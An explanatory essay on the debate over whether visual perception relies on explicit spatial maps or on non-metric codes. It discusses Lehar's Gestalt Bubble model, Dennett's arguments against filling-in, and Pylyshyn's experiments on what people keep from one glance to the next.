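# Spatial Maps and Non-Metric Codes in Perception and in Vision Models

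## What is meant by a spatial map and by a code

Spatial vision is the ability to see what direction things are in, how far away they are, and how they are arranged relative to one another. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer vision researchers have all studied it, and the same disagreement occurs in each field. Suppose someone looks at a table and sees a cup to the left of a lamp, with bare table in between. Something in that person's brain must carry the information that the cup is on the left. The disagreement is about whether that something must itself be spread out, with one part for the cup's place, another for the lamp's, and more parts in between for the bare table. The alternative is that signals with no such arrangement can carry the same information, much as the word "left" still means left when it is printed at the right-hand edge of a page.

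An *explicit spatial map* is a representation with a separate element for each location, in which neighbouring elements stand for neighbouring locations. A *code* carries information about a scene by a rule of correspondence, and it need not resemble the scene's layout. (Strictly, a map needs a rule of correspondence too, so "map versus code" really means codes with a layout versus codes without one.)

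### Content and medium

The content of a representation is what it represents. Its medium is the material it is made of and how that material is arranged. For example, the content of a road sign may be that a town lies 12 kilometres ahead, while its medium is paint on metal, no part of which is 12 kilometres long.

The content of a representation is easier to confuse with its medium in vision than in a road sign, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized this confusion. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, Dennett (1992) discussed an illusion in which two spots flash one after the other and people see a single spot glide across the gap. The spot seems to them to move continuously, so their brains must have represented it as moving continuously. This does not show that their brains produced a series of in-between positions. A sentence about the moon's path round the earth can represent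 continuous motion without itself being continuous. Dennett allowed that the brain might produce the in-between positions, but he argued that introspection reveals only content, so experiments have to determine the medium.

Similarly, the cup and the lamp look spread out, but this is a fact about content and does not by itself show whether the medium is spread out too. A neuroscientist who finds no spatial layout in a brain area also has not shown that the area carries no spatial information.

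### Two dots in four formats

A simplified version of the scene has two dots on a sheet of squared paper, ten columns by ten rows, with the rows counted from the bottom. Dot A, the cup, is at column 2, row 3. Dot B, the top of the lamp, is at column 6, row 6. Below, a "reader" is any process that uses the stored result, whether a later brain area, a line of a program or a person with a pencil.

**A filled-in grid** divides the table into a hundred cells, with A written in one, B in another, and 0 in the remaining 98. It records both positions to the nearest cell, along with the distance and direction between them. It also explicitly marks each empty cell. The reader must know what the marks mean, which cells count as neighbours, and how many centimetres a cell stands for. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979), who defended the view that mental images are picture-like, pointed out that any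 part of such a representation represents a part of the thing, as the left half of the grid represents the left half of the table. Sentences lack this property. The word "my", they noted, is part of the phrase "my car" but stands for no part of the car.

**A list of coordinates.** This list records A at (2, 3) and B at (6, 6). It preserves both positions, and the distance between them can be calculated with the Pythagorean theorem as √((6 − 2)² + (6 − 3)²) = 5 column widths. The list can also be more precise than the grid, because it can include fractional coordinates such as 2.25. The reader must know where the count starts, which number is the column, what the unit is, and how to calculate a distance. The list has no entry for the bare parts of the table, so a reader can infer them only by assuming that anything not listed is absent from the scene.

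A **relation**, such as "A is left of B", keeps the left-to-right order of the dots and drops everything else. Of the 9,900 ways to put two dots in different cells of the grid, 4,500 fit this description. The reader must know what "left of" means, from whose viewpoint, and what follows from it (if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C).

**A pattern over broadly tuned units.** Six units each have a preferred column: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A unit responds at strength 1 to a dot in its preferred column, and the response falls by a quarter with each column of distance until it reaches 0. For a dot at column *x* and a unit that prefers column *c*, the response is therefore max(0, 1 − |*x* − *c*|/4). The cup at column 2 produces the responses 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, and the lamp at column 6 produces 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The unit that prefers column 4 responds equally to both, so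 its response alone does not distinguish them. However, the average of the preferred columns, weighted by the units' responses, is exactly 2 for the cup and exactly 6 for the lamp. This also works between preferred columns. A dot at column 3 produces 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, and the average is 3. Near the ends of the bank, the average shifts inwards unless there are more units beyond them. A second bank of six units can encode rows in the same way.

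Reading this pattern requires knowing what each unit prefers and how many dots to expect. If both dots drive the same bank, the responses add up to 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, and the average position they give is column 4, which is bare table. A reader that expects two dots can still find columns 2 and 6 by trying pairs, but it cannot determine which of the two dots is the cup.

### Scrambling the grid

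If we number the cells of the grid from 1 to 100, row by row from the bottom, the cup's mark is in cell 22 and the lamp's is in cell 56. We then move the contents of every cell by a fixed rule, in which the new cell number is the remainder when 37 times the old number is divided by 101. No two cells' contents end up in the same cell. The cup's mark moves to cell 6, in column 6, and the lamp's moves to cell 52, in column 2, so on the paper the cup's mark is now to the *right* of the lamp's.

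A reader who knows the rule can recover all the original positions. Multiplying address 6 by 71 and taking the remainder after division by 101 gives 22, the cup's original cell, and the same step turns 52 into 56, the lamp's. The content is still a cup to the left of a lamp, but neighboring cells are no longer stored at neighboring addresses. Cell 23, just to the right of the cup, is now at address 43, while the cup is at address 6. Any process that passes something from one address to the next, such as blurring an image or tracing an outline, will now produce nonsense.

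Blurring can be made to work again without moving the cells back. If we wire each cell to the cell that used to be its right-hand neighbour, and do the same for the other directions, the process can follow the wires. Whether the rewired grid counts as a map depends on the criterion, since it behaves like one but its cells are not laid out like one on the paper. The best-known defenders of spatial representation have mostly cared about behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Quasi-Pictorial Theory of Imagery, and its Problems* describes the computer model that went with Kosslyn's theory, which stored an image in an array of cells. Cells that appear side by side on the screen need not be side by side in the machine's memory chips, as long as the program treats them as neighbours. The vision researcher Steven Lehar argued for a full three-dimensional replica of the scene in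 the brain, but *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience* (Lehar, 2003) allows the replica's elements to be scattered at random, as long as the working connections between them survive.

If neighbourhood is just a matter of how a process treats the cells, then a list of coordinates can have it too, because a programmer could write a process that moves a dot only one column at a time. The remaining difference is that a grid, scrambled or not, has an element for every location, including the empty ones, and the list does not. There is also a difference in effort. *Computational Imagery*, a paper on programs that reason with arrays, gives the example of finding which countries lie north of Germany. A program can derive the answer from stored statements about which country is north of which, but it has to go through all of them and apply a general rule repeatedly.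 *Computational Imagery* grants that the array adds no information and claims only that it can make the reasoning more efficient.

### Three questions inside "map versus code"

People who ask whether the brain uses a map or a code are usually asking several questions at once. These may include whether the medium is laid out like the scene, whether the representation preserves distances, and whether one unit or many represent a place. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

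| Format | Medium laid out like the scene? | Distances preserved? | Units for one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid | Yes | Yes | One |
| Scrambled grid, no wires | No | Yes, given the rule | One |
| Coordinate list | No | Yes | No unit for a place |
| "A is left of B" | No | No | No unit for a place |
| Tuned units in random order | No | Yes, given their preferences | Several |
| Tuned units in order of preference | Yes, coarsely | Yes, given their preferences | Several |
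| Metro diagram | Yes, in order only | No | One |

A *metric* representation preserves distances and angles, while a *non-metric* one preserves only weaker relations such as order, adjacency or "left of". The six tuned units form a *distributed code*, in which many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. This code is metric, as the averaging showed, and shuffling the units does not change that. A metro diagram is laid out like a map but is non-metric. It keeps the order of the stations, but stations equally spaced on the diagram may be one kilometre or six apart in the city.

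A layout can also distort distances without misrepresenting them. Lehar imagined a model of a block on a table, squashed in depth like a relief on a coin. If the scale for depth shrinks by the same factor, the model still represents an ordinary block, only with coarser resolution in depth. He likewise allowed for a model folded like the brain's surface. A model that only sorted things into foreground and background would fail, because it would not give each point its own depth.

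These distinctions matter for the brain because it contains *retinotopic maps*, areas whose neurons are arranged in the same order as the points on the retina to which they respond. The largest and most detailed is the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, whose map is distorted. Its neurons respond to overlapping patches of the retina, so a single point of light drives many of them. This area has a spatial layout and is also a distributed code, so a map and a distributed code are not mutually exclusive. Whether later brain areas use the layout is a separate question.

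A single left-of statement leaves thousands of arrangements open, but many non-metric constraints together can narrow the possibilities. Non-metric multidimensional scaling, a technique used in psychology, builds a spatial arrangement of a set of items from only the rank order of the distances among them (this pair is closer than that pair). *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* recounts that the order alone constrains the arrangement when there are more points than dimensions. The order never fixes the overall scale, since doubling every distance leaves the order unchanged.

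### Isomorphism and decoding

The word "isomorphism" literally means sameness of form (Luchins and Luchins, 1999, *Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory*). In this dispute it means a match of structure between two things. In the stronger kind, *first-order* isomorphism, the representation itself has the layout of the scene, as in the ordinary grid. In the weaker kind, *second-order* isomorphism, only the similarities among representations match the similarities among the things. For example, the state that stands for a square must be more like the state for a near-square than like the state for a circle, but it doesn't have to be square itself.

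The tuned units illustrate the weaker kind. The difference between two response patterns is the sum of the differences unit by unit. The patterns for columns 2 and 3 differ by 1, those for columns 2 and 4 by 2, those for 2 and 6 by 3, and those for 2 and 8 by 4. Columns further apart have less similar patterns, so the similarities preserve the order of the distances. They do not preserve the proportions, since a gap of six columns produces only four times the difference that a gap of one does. A reader can therefore use the units' preferences to get an exact measurement from the same six numbers, but comparing whole patterns gives only a ranking. Shuffling the units changes none of these differences, so a second-order isomorphism can survive the complete loss of spatial layout.

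*Decoding* means using an outside procedure to recover a feature of the scene from recorded activity. An experimenter decodes the cup's column by recording the six responses and calculating their weighted average. Once the experimenter has found the rule, the scrambled grid is as easy to decode as the ordinary one. Successful decoding therefore shows that the information is present. It is not evidence that the medium has a layout or that the brain or machine under study reads the information as the experimenter did.

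### Function and experience

A claim about function concerns what a system can do with a representation, such as reach for the cup, report which object is on the left, or notice that there is room for a third object between two others. A claim about experience concerns how the table looks to someone, especially its *extendedness*, the felt quality of space as spread out, with regions that overlap, join and contain one another. Someone can accept that a code without layout is enough for reaching and reporting but deny that it could explain how the table looks.

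The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a person can learn to call squares "square" if some internal event occurs regularly when squares are in view, and that the event's own shape makes no difference. Lehar answered that this explains the naming but not the experience of a continuous, filled, square region. Dennett holds that nothing is left out, because once the brain has registered that a region is uniformly pink, it does not need to produce any further display.

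Behavioural evidence bears more directly on function than on layout or experience. Shepard and his co-workers timed people as they imagined objects turning, and found evidence of internal states that pass through the intermediate orientations in step with a real rotation. Hinton pointed out, and credited Shepard with recognizing, that this correspondence does not show that the internal states are laid out in space like the objects.

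The functional question is easier to test in artificial networks. These consist of simple units arranged in *layers*. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds them up, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result, called its *activation*. Together, a layer's activations serve as the network's representation of the image at that stage. In some networks, the units of a layer form a grid that follows the image; others cut the image into squares and add to each a signal for its position. Where the activations are stored in the computer's memory doesn't affect what the network computes, so, as with the scrambled grid, any layout the network has lies in its connections. A researcher can read and alter every activation, then check whether the network still identifies the cup as being to the left of the lamp. This tests function without requiring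 a view on whether the network experiences anything.

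## The case for a spatial picture in the brain

Lehar arrived at his idea of a three-dimensional replica of the scene by arguing from what seeing is like. He published the argument in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2003, alongside comments from other researchers. The argument grew out of Gestalt psychology, a school that began in Germany in the early twentieth century and studied how people see organized wholes, such as a triangle where there are only three separate marks.

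### From Köhler to Lehar

The Kanizsa triangle is an illusion in which three black discs with wedges missing sit at the corners of an undrawn triangle. People see a white triangle lying over the discs, brighter than the paper and with edges that are not drawn on it. In *Gestalt Isomorphism and the Quantification of Spatial Perception* (1999), Lehar argues that because this illusory surface looks almost exactly like a real one, the brain must be able to construct surfaces that look real. He infers that the brain also constructs the ordinary surfaces around the triangle, and that everything a person sees is an internal copy.

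Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, proposed that electric fields in the brain form a pattern that mirrors the layout of the perceived scene. That theory failed, at least in the form he gave it. Lehar holds that isomorphism does not depend on any particular mechanism. If neurons as we now understand them cannot produce a spatial replica, he says, then our understanding of neurons has to change. Many possible physiological findings would therefore not count against isomorphism, but the case for it then depends almost entirely on the argument from experience.

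The psychologist Riccardo Luccio, one of the commentators, thought Lehar had misread Köhler. On Luccio's reading, Köhler claimed that neighbouring parts of a brain process interact in the same way as neighbouring parts of the visual field, but not that either one causes or depicts the other. The idea of an internal copy of the outside world would then be Lehar's own addition.

### The argument

Lehar starts from the chain of events in vision. Light from a page enters the eye, the eye sends signals to the brain, and the reader's experience comes at the end of this chain. The page as experienced is therefore inside the reader's head, and so is the rest of the experienced room, including the head that the reader seems to have. Lehar concludes that the inside of your real skull lies beyond the walls of the room you see, or beyond the dome of the sky. He means this topologically, since a brain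 scan would not show a tiny room. He reports that colleagues who thought it too obvious to state that experience is inside the head often found this conclusion absurd. Dreams help his case, because in a dream the brain produces a surrounding world without input from the eyes.

The argument itself has four steps.

1. An experience and the brain state responsible for it are two aspects of one thing. Similarly, a register in a computer holds a voltage when an engineer measures it and a brightness value when a program reads it.
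2. The experience cannot contain more information than the brain state. The psychologist Müller proposed this in 1896 as his *psychophysical postulate*.
3. Visual experience is a solid volume. It contains objects with coloured surfaces, each point of which appears at a definite depth, and it also contains the empty space around them.
4. The brain state must therefore be explicitly volumetric, with a value for every point in the perceived volume.

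The second step works well for colour. Light has a separate intensity at every wavelength, but people's experience of colour varies only in hue, saturation and brightness. It would be very odd if the brain produced these three dimensions of experience from a state that varied in only two. Experiments on which colours look alike had shown what the brain needs to encode long before physiologists could check.

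The fourth step needs more than Müller's postulate. Suppose the perceived volume is a block of a million elements, 100 along each side, and the scene is one flat wall running through it. Three numbers fix the wall's position and tilt. A program can use those numbers and a rule to work out whether each element is wall or empty space. The three numbers and the rule therefore contain all the information in the filled-in block, and a brain state that stored only them would satisfy the postulate.

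Lehar was aware of the gap. In his 1999 paper, he says that isomorphism makes explicit what Müller only implied, that for structured experiences an equal number of dimensions means a similar form. In 2003 he added a comparison with videotape. The magnetic patterns on a tape do not resemble a picture, and they count as a recording of one only because a player can turn them into a spatial image on a screen. If the brain had only such patterns, he argues, the spatial image we experience would exist nowhere in the physical world. But this assumes that the experience is like the image on the screen, not like the information the tape encodes about that image. Dennett rejects that assumption, as do Pessoa, Thompson and Noë.

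### How the Gestalt Bubble works

Lehar's Gestalt Bubble models the perceived volume as a block of elements. Each element is either transparent, representing empty space, or opaque, representing a piece of surface. An opaque element also has a colour and an orientation, and it can be part of a flat surface, a corner, or an edge where one surface ends in front of another.

Each opaque element in a flat surface influences its neighbours. It encourages those in its own plane to become opaque and to tilt the same way, and it pushes those in front of it and behind it towards transparency. Lehar gives the strength of this influence as

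F = e^(−r²) × [2 sin^P(α) − 1] × |cos^Q(θ)|

Here *r* is the distance to the neighbour, α is the angle between the neighbour's direction and a line perpendicular to the surface, and θ is the difference in tilt between the two elements. P and Q set how stiff the surface is. For a parallel neighbour one unit away, F is about +0.37 if the neighbour lies in the plane and about −0.37 if it lies perpendicular to the plane. At two units, these values shrink to about ±0.02. The influence changes from encouragement to suppression at 45 degrees out of the plane when P = 2, and at about 21 degrees when P = 10, making the sheet thinner and stiffer.

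If the elements start in random states, any few that happen to line up will strengthen one another and bring others into line, until a continuous sheet forms. No element contains a plan of the sheet. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had made the same point with a soap bubble, which becomes round through local tension alone.

The image from the eye limits where sheets can form. A line in a flat image could come from an edge at any depth, so in the model it acts on a whole plane of elements running back through the block, making them more likely to become corners or surface edges. Where three lines meet in a Y, the three planes intersect, and the most stable result is a single corner with three faces at right angles. The corner can point towards the viewer or away, and an isolated Y flips between the two. If the Y is the middle of an outline drawing of a cube, the surrounding lines usually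 keep the corner pointing towards the viewer. Endless solid shapes would cast the same image, and the model settles into the most stable one.

A finite block also has to represent a world that extends without limit. Lehar shapes the block as a sphere around the viewer's body and compresses distance. An object at distance *r* is placed at π − 2 arctan(1/(2r)) from the centre, which increases from 0 for an object at the viewer to π for one infinitely far away. The model's distance scale shrinks in the same proportion, so the viewer does not notice the compression itself. But the viewer does notice that depth becomes coarser with distance and finally disappears, which is why the moon and far-off mountains look pasted on the sky.

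This formula compresses distance steeply because its unit is the separation of the eyes, about six centimetres. An object 60 centimetres away is 97 per cent of the way to the outer surface, which leaves almost no depth for the rest of the room. Lehar uses the formula only as an example of compression, and a larger unit would spread the room out, but he does not derive the right unit.

### What "explicit" requires

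Lehar requires only *functional* isomorphism, meaning that the system must behave as if it had the shape of the scene, so the replica can be folded or scrambled. He concedes that an orderly layout only improves efficiency, by keeping the wiring short.

With this concession, the theory no longer predicts anything about the shape of brain tissue. The absence of any brain area that looks like a room would not count against the theory, and a neat map of the retina in the cortex does little to support it. It still claims that the brain holds a value for every perceived location, including empty ones, along with connections between neighbouring locations and ways to move, turn and resize whatever is stored there.

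This is still a substantial claim, but functional isomorphism doesn't support all of it. A program that stores the eight corners of a block and recalculates them as the block turns would give the same answers about the block as a filled-in replica. If behaving like the scene is enough, then the eight corners are enough. Lehar would reject them because they give no value for the points in between, but the requirement that those points have values comes from the step that Müller's postulate could not justify.

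### Lloyd's colour parallel

The philosopher Dan Lloyd attacked the same step. Lehar had written that because the world appears as a spatial structure, there must be a spatial representation in the brain. Lloyd replaced "spatial" with "coloured" in this argument. His coffee looked brown, but nobody would conclude from this that part of his brain was brown.

Lloyd did the same with a more careful version of Lehar's argument, which appeals to the fact that objects keep their identity as they rotate, move and change in size. He replaced those three changes with hue, saturation and brightness. Colours can be arranged in a solid figure that places similar colours close together and captures how they look relative to one another, but it does not follow that a solid of that shape exists somewhere in the brain. For space, Lloyd pointed to the virtual worlds on the web, which behave like three-dimensional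 scenes although their files contain only code.

Lehar wrote his article before he saw any of this, but it discusses colour at length. He says that the brain must store colours in a structure with the same information as the colour solid, because people can compare far more pairs of colours than the brain could plausibly list one by one. This requires a brain state that can vary in three ways, but it doesn't have to form an actual solid. By the same standard, three numbers would be enough to represent a location.

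However, colour and space differ in a way that helps Lehar. A uniform patch has one colour, so it occupies only one point in the colour solid. A square occupies many points in space and, as he notes, a person sees all of them together, each in its place relative to the others. One set of three numbers cannot represent that. A list of surfaces with their coordinates could, but it would have no entries for the air between them. Lloyd's parallel therefore refutes the general inference from how things look to what the brain is like, and Lehar still has to show that people experience the air point by point.

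Lehar proposed a test of whether the brain maps space. An experimenter would ask people which points on a surface look nearer to one another, and which look as if they lie between others. If their judgements match the real arrangement, he says, the representation must be spatially mapped. He thought the result was so obvious that the experiment was not worth running. But the tuned units in random order would also pass, since a reader who knew what each unit was tuned to could recover every position. The test would therefore show only that the brain preserves spatial relations, which all his critics can accept.

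### How much volume people experience

In *Bursting the bubble*, the vision scientist McLoughlin (2003) argued that Occam's razor favours a simpler representation. He imagined a computer that stores each object as a token with three coordinates and stores nothing for empty space. Such a machine could still deal with the objects around it, but McLoughlin left open what it might experience.

He also doubted that the third step describes experience correctly. The world seems equally detailed in every direction, but the eye picks up fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Most people are surprised to learn this, and to learn that each eye has a blind spot. If introspection misses such basic facts, it is a poor way to find out what the brain contains. When people need detail they can look again, so the brain has little reason to store it. Lloyd reported that outside the focus of his attention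 he experienced only a very indefinite kind of space. The psychologist David Booth objected to Lehar's drawing of a man on a straight road whose edges meet both ahead of him and behind him, because nobody has ever looked both ways down a road at once.

Lehar's article already concedes some of this. In his model, each glance updates one part of the sphere, and parts that aren't updated gradually fade. That is why people hit their heads on a shelf when they stand up after bending under it for a while. But he insists that people perceive empty space with the same geometrical precision as solid objects. The argument depends on this part of his description more than any other, and he offers no measurement of it because he thinks it is too obvious to need one.

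McLoughlin himself was willing to accept a fuzzy three-dimensional representation that guides the eyes, and even a coarse representation of this kind is a volume. The dispute is then over whether the brain fills in the space between objects. Simplicity alone can't settle it, because a representation that is simple to store may be slow to use.

Lehar also appeals to patients with *hemineglect*, who ignore one side of space after brain damage. They may eat only the food on the right half of a plate. One patient, asked to imagine a familiar place from one side, could recall only what lay to the right. When the patient imagined facing the other way, he or she recalled the objects that had been missing but not the ones recalled before. Lehar interprets this as damage to half of an internal space. Other researchers have attributed it to lopsided attention, but Lehar replies that attention does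 not explain the spatial structure of what patients do notice. The case suggests that the brain organizes remembered scenes by direction from the viewer. It doesn't show whether the brain represents them as a filled-in volume or as a list, because a fault that blocked every list entry marked "left" would have the same effect.

### Whether the model explains anything

The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch sympathized with the wish to describe perception at a level above neurons, but he did not think that Lehar's description explained perception. A model built to match how things look will naturally do so, and Duch doubted that it could account for any observation not already implicit in its premises. He feared that modelling perception would become an exercise in computer graphics. Another commentator, Slobodan Marković, made a similar complaint, arguing that an exact description of the Earth's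 path doesn't explain that path unless it includes the sun and the other planets.

Lehar said in the article that his model was closer to a quantitative description of experience than to a theory of how the brain computes. He thought the description had to come first. Physiologists had learned what to look for from measurements of colour experience, and he hoped the same would happen for space. This is a fair defence of the project, but it weakens the conclusion, because if the block of elements describes the experience, it cannot also serve as evidence that the brain contains such a block.

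In one respect, Lehar's model does more than describe how things look, because its surfaces pull on one another. In experiments Lehar cites, people adjusted a marker until it seemed to lie at the same depth as an illusory surface, and reported that the surface bent towards the marker when the marker came close. A sheet held together by local forces might bend this way. But these results came before the model, and Lehar did not use it to predict how far the surface would bend.

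Lehar also argued that existing neural models were inadequate. He said that Stephen Grossberg's model stored only one depth for each point in the image, so it could not represent a transparent surface with another surface behind it. Grossberg answered that his 1994 paper had dealt with transparency, and that his group had since simulated it and many other three-dimensional effects using known properties of cells in the visual cortex. If Grossberg is right, Lehar loses one of his reasons for thinking that current neuroscience has reached a dead end.

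### Viewers and machines

An older objection to pictures in the head is that someone would have to look at them. That viewer, or *homunculus*, would need a picture in its own head, with another viewer inside, and so on. Lehar replies that the replica is data for other processes to use, and that if a picture needed a viewer, so would any other stored information. He suggests that attractive objects in the replica might pull the body towards them and dangerous ones push it away, like forces in a field. The small figure at the centre is the person's perception of their own body and does not need to watch anything.

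This answers the objection that a picture in the brain would need an endless series of viewers, but the same answer works for codes, since a process can also use a list of coordinates without a homunculus. At most, the field of forces explains why a spatial format might be convenient for navigation.

Lehar draws two arguments from artificial vision. First, a program connected to a camera has access only to the values in the computer's memory, not to the objects in front of the lens. He thinks people are in the same position, and challenges anyone who believes that we perceive the world directly to build a machine that does so. Second, he observed that computers were bad at working out the layout of a scene with shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects, while even simple animals could do it. He concluded that biological vision must work on different principles. He was judging the machines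 of 2003, and computer vision has since improved so much at these tasks that this second argument has lost most of its force.

Neither point explains why a replica should come with experience. Birgitta Dresp, another commentator, asked what mechanism makes the picture available to consciousness. Lehar proposes in his article that all matter has some very primitive form of experience, and that a system experiences the structure of its own energy. On this view, a soap bubble, if it experienced anything, would experience being a sphere under tension. In a digital computer, each logic gate responds only to its own inputs, so any experience there would be fragmented.

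Lehar treats this as a separate issue from whether the brain's representation is spatial, but it is hard to combine with functional isomorphism. If a system experiences the physical pattern of its energy, a brain with a scrambled replica should experience a scrambled room. To keep both ideas, he would have to say that the connections among the elements determine the form of the experience, wherever the elements are. A digital image spread over several memory chips, his own example of harmless scrambling, would then be a candidate for unified spatial experience if its connections played the same role.

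## The case that coded signals are enough

Lehar used his comparison to videotape to ask where in the brain the playback happens. Dennett had raised the same question eleven years earlier, in his 1992 paper on filling in, and answered that there doesn't have to be any playback. He argued that if the brain already has the instructions for a coloured image, carrying them out would add nothing.

### Three ways to colour a parrot

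Dennett starts with an outline drawing of a parrot and considers three ways to colour it. In *colour-by-colours*, each region gets real pigment, as in a photographic slide, where red dye stands for red. In *colour-by-bit-map*, every pixel (a tiny cell of a grid laid over the drawing) gets a number that stands for a colour. In *colour-by-numbers*, each region gets a single number, as in a painting book.

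If the parrot's wing is uniformly red and covers 2,000 pixels, the bit-map contains the number for red 2,000 times, while colour-by-numbers contains it once, along with the wing's outline. A program can get the right colour for any point on the wing from either one. With the bit-map it looks up the pixel, but with colour-by-numbers it must first find which outline the point falls inside. Dennett's numbers stand for any physical quantity that could vary in a brain, such as a neuron's firing rate. The numbers needn't be arbitrary, since similar colours can have similar numbers.

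Nobody thinks the brain uses colour-by-colours, because the last coloured image in the visual system is the one on the retina. But Dennett suspected that people who talk about the brain "filling in" a colour still imagine some inner substitute for paint, which he mockingly named "figment". His objection doesn't apply to Lehar's block of elements, which is a three-dimensional bit-map containing values, not paint, so the serious choice is between a bit-map and a label.

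Dennett uses labels to explain neon colour spreading, an illusion in which people looking at thin red lines see a pink glow on the white paper between them. He supposes that one brain circuit picks out a bounded region. A second circuit, which is good at colour but poor at location, registers a particular shade, "pink #97", and this label becomes attached to the whole region. On his account, the brain does not then have to fill the region with pink.

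### From seeming continuous to being continuous

In 1976, Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested the illusion of the gliding spot with flashes of two different colours, an experiment Dennett calls *colour phi*. When a green flash followed a red one, people saw a single spot that turned abruptly from red to green partway across, and they could mark the place with a pointer. But the green light had not yet come on when the spot seemed to be halfway. The neurophysiologist John Eccles concluded that the mind plays tricks with time.

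A less drastic explanation is that the brain delays the experience until it has received both flashes and inserted the missing images between them. Dennett replies that the brain can't select those images until it has determined that one spot moved and roughly where it changed colour. Once it has determined this, the person can already report the motion and point to the place. He adds that reaction-time evidence contradicts the delay.

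Dennett's argument about the single-coloured spot therefore still holds. If experience depends on the brain, as is usually assumed, people's brains must have represented the spot as moving and changing colour, but they could have done so without a separate stage for each place along the path. The same reasoning applies to space, since a single "#97" can represent a whole region as pink.

Dennett's other main case is a wall papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A person entering the room sees at once that they are all Marilyns. But only the *fovea*, the small central part of the retina, has the resolution to tell a Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob, and the person looks directly at only a few. On Dennett's account, the brain identifies those few, gets no sign that the others differ, and labels the region "more Marilyns". He thinks it almost certain that the brain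 does not copy the detailed portrait across an internal map of the wall.

This argument from the limits of the eye works well against a detailed bit-map. But the brain could still have a coarser map, with a blob in each place and the label "Marilyn" attached to all the blobs.

Dennett treats the blind spot, the patch of retina without receptors, in a similar way. People notice no hole there even when they look at plaid. In his view, no part of the brain has ever received signals from that patch, so no part registers their absence. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998), in *Finding out about filling-in*, pointed out that he alternates between two explanations. The first is that the brain ignores the absence and has no representation devoted to the patch, and the second is that it attaches a label, which is a representation but not one spread out in space. Evidence that the brain represents something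 at the blind spot would refute only the first explanation.

### What Dennett leaves to experiment

Dennett allows that the brain might use a bit-map for the pink glow, with the value #97 in every cell. He says experiments would have to decide whether a value has to travel across an array or a single label is enough. He writes that he would be impressed if experiments showed the colour spreading slowly from the red lines to the edges of the region. Pessoa and colleagues answered that experiments on brightness had already found something similar. In a comment published with their article, Dennett admitted that he had not known about much of this work.

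He was less neutral than the concession suggests. His "thrifty producer principle" is that the brain shouldn't waste effort on something that nobody will look at, and in his 1991 book he had called filling-in a "dead giveaway" of belief in an inner theatre. But how much effort filling-in takes depends on how the cells are connected. In tissue where every cell already has connections to its neighbours, passing a value along could take less effort than working out which region each point belongs to. And spreading a value doesn't require anyone to look at the result, since it could simply be how the brain reaches its conclusion.

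### Why experience and brain need not match

Pessoa and colleagues agree with Dennett's logic but think some neural filling-in occurs. They argue against a rule they call *analytic isomorphism*. According to this rule, an account of an experience is complete only when it identifies a final stage in the brain where neural activity has the same structure as the experience, usually the same spatial structure.

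They illustrate it with the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet effect. Two rectangles reflect the same amount of light except in a narrow strip along their shared border, but one looks brighter than the other all over. Someone who accepts the rule will reason that some group of neurons must match what people see, with two even levels of activity and a step between them, and that the brain must therefore have filled in both regions from the border. In 1978, Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich had objected that the process might end with strong activity at the border. Logic does not require a further stage, they said, though experiments might find one.

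Dejan Todorović defended the matching rule by arguing that perceptual states are, at some level of description, neural states. Pessoa and colleagues reply that this supports the rule only if each type of experience is identical with one type of neural state. If different neural states can produce the same experience, as many philosophers hold, then the identity is no reason to expect a shared layout. Lehar allows for scrambled replicas, which implies that different physical arrangements can support the same experience.

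In his comment, Dennett asked what should replace the matching rule, since experience must correspond to the brain somehow. *Filling-in is for finding out* (1998), the reply to the commentators, proposes that each particular experience has some neural basis that is enough to produce it by natural law, other things being equal. The proposal allows that basis to be a map, a label or a mixture of the two.

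### Pylyshyn on the inner display

*Seeing and Visualizing* (Pylyshyn, 2002) argues against an inner picture, mainly from experiments on what people keep from one glance to the next. The fovea covers about as much of a scene as a thumb at arm's length, and the eyes jump to a new place several times a second, yet people seem to see a wide, steady and detailed scene. Pylyshyn thinks breadth and stability are properties of the scene, and that people who conclude the brain adds each glance to a large internal picture mistake them for properties of the representation.

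If the brain built up a picture from successive glances, the shapes seen in those glances should combine. Kevin O'Regan and Ariane Lévy-Schoen showed people one pattern before an eye movement and another after it, but people did not see the figure the two would have formed together. David Irwin found that people retained the positions of only four or five dots from a pattern.

The "devil's pitchfork" is a drawing that makes sense at each end but can't depict one solid object. People usually see quickly that something is wrong. This is much harder to notice when the drawing is too long for its two ends to fall on the fovea together, even though a complete inner picture would contain both ends.

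Pylyshyn proposes instead that people carry labels from glance to glance. Julian Hochberg cut drawings of ambiguous figures, such as a wire cube, into six vertical slices and showed them one after another. When the whole sequence took about half a second, people recognized the solid shape equally well however he had cut the drawing. When it took two or three seconds, which is closer to normal viewing, they recognized the shape only if the slices kept the corners whole. A stored picture should have preserved the pieces either way. But if people use each corner to decide what kind of edge a line is ("this is an outside edge"), and keep that label until the next corner appears, then cutting through the corners removes the information they need. The fast condition suggests a brief picture-like store, and Pylyshyn accepts one that lasts about a quarter of a second.

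He also cites errors of memory as evidence. Children who have seen a tilted glass of coloured water tend to choose a drawing in which the water's surface is parallel or perpendicular to the sides of the glass. They confuse a shape with its mirror image more often than with a tilted copy. Chess masters who see a position from a real game for five seconds can reproduce it almost perfectly, but with randomly placed pieces they do no better than novices. Someone recalling a party may remember that Jones and Smith stood together talking but not who was on the left. A picture would have to put Jones on one side or the other, whereas a description can leave this out.

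The philosopher Michael Tye objected that such examples concern only memory, and that pictures can be vague too. Pylyshyn answered that the display was supposed to be a memory, because its purpose was to hold information from earlier glances. He also said that blurring part of a picture is just a way of inviting the viewer to ignore that part.

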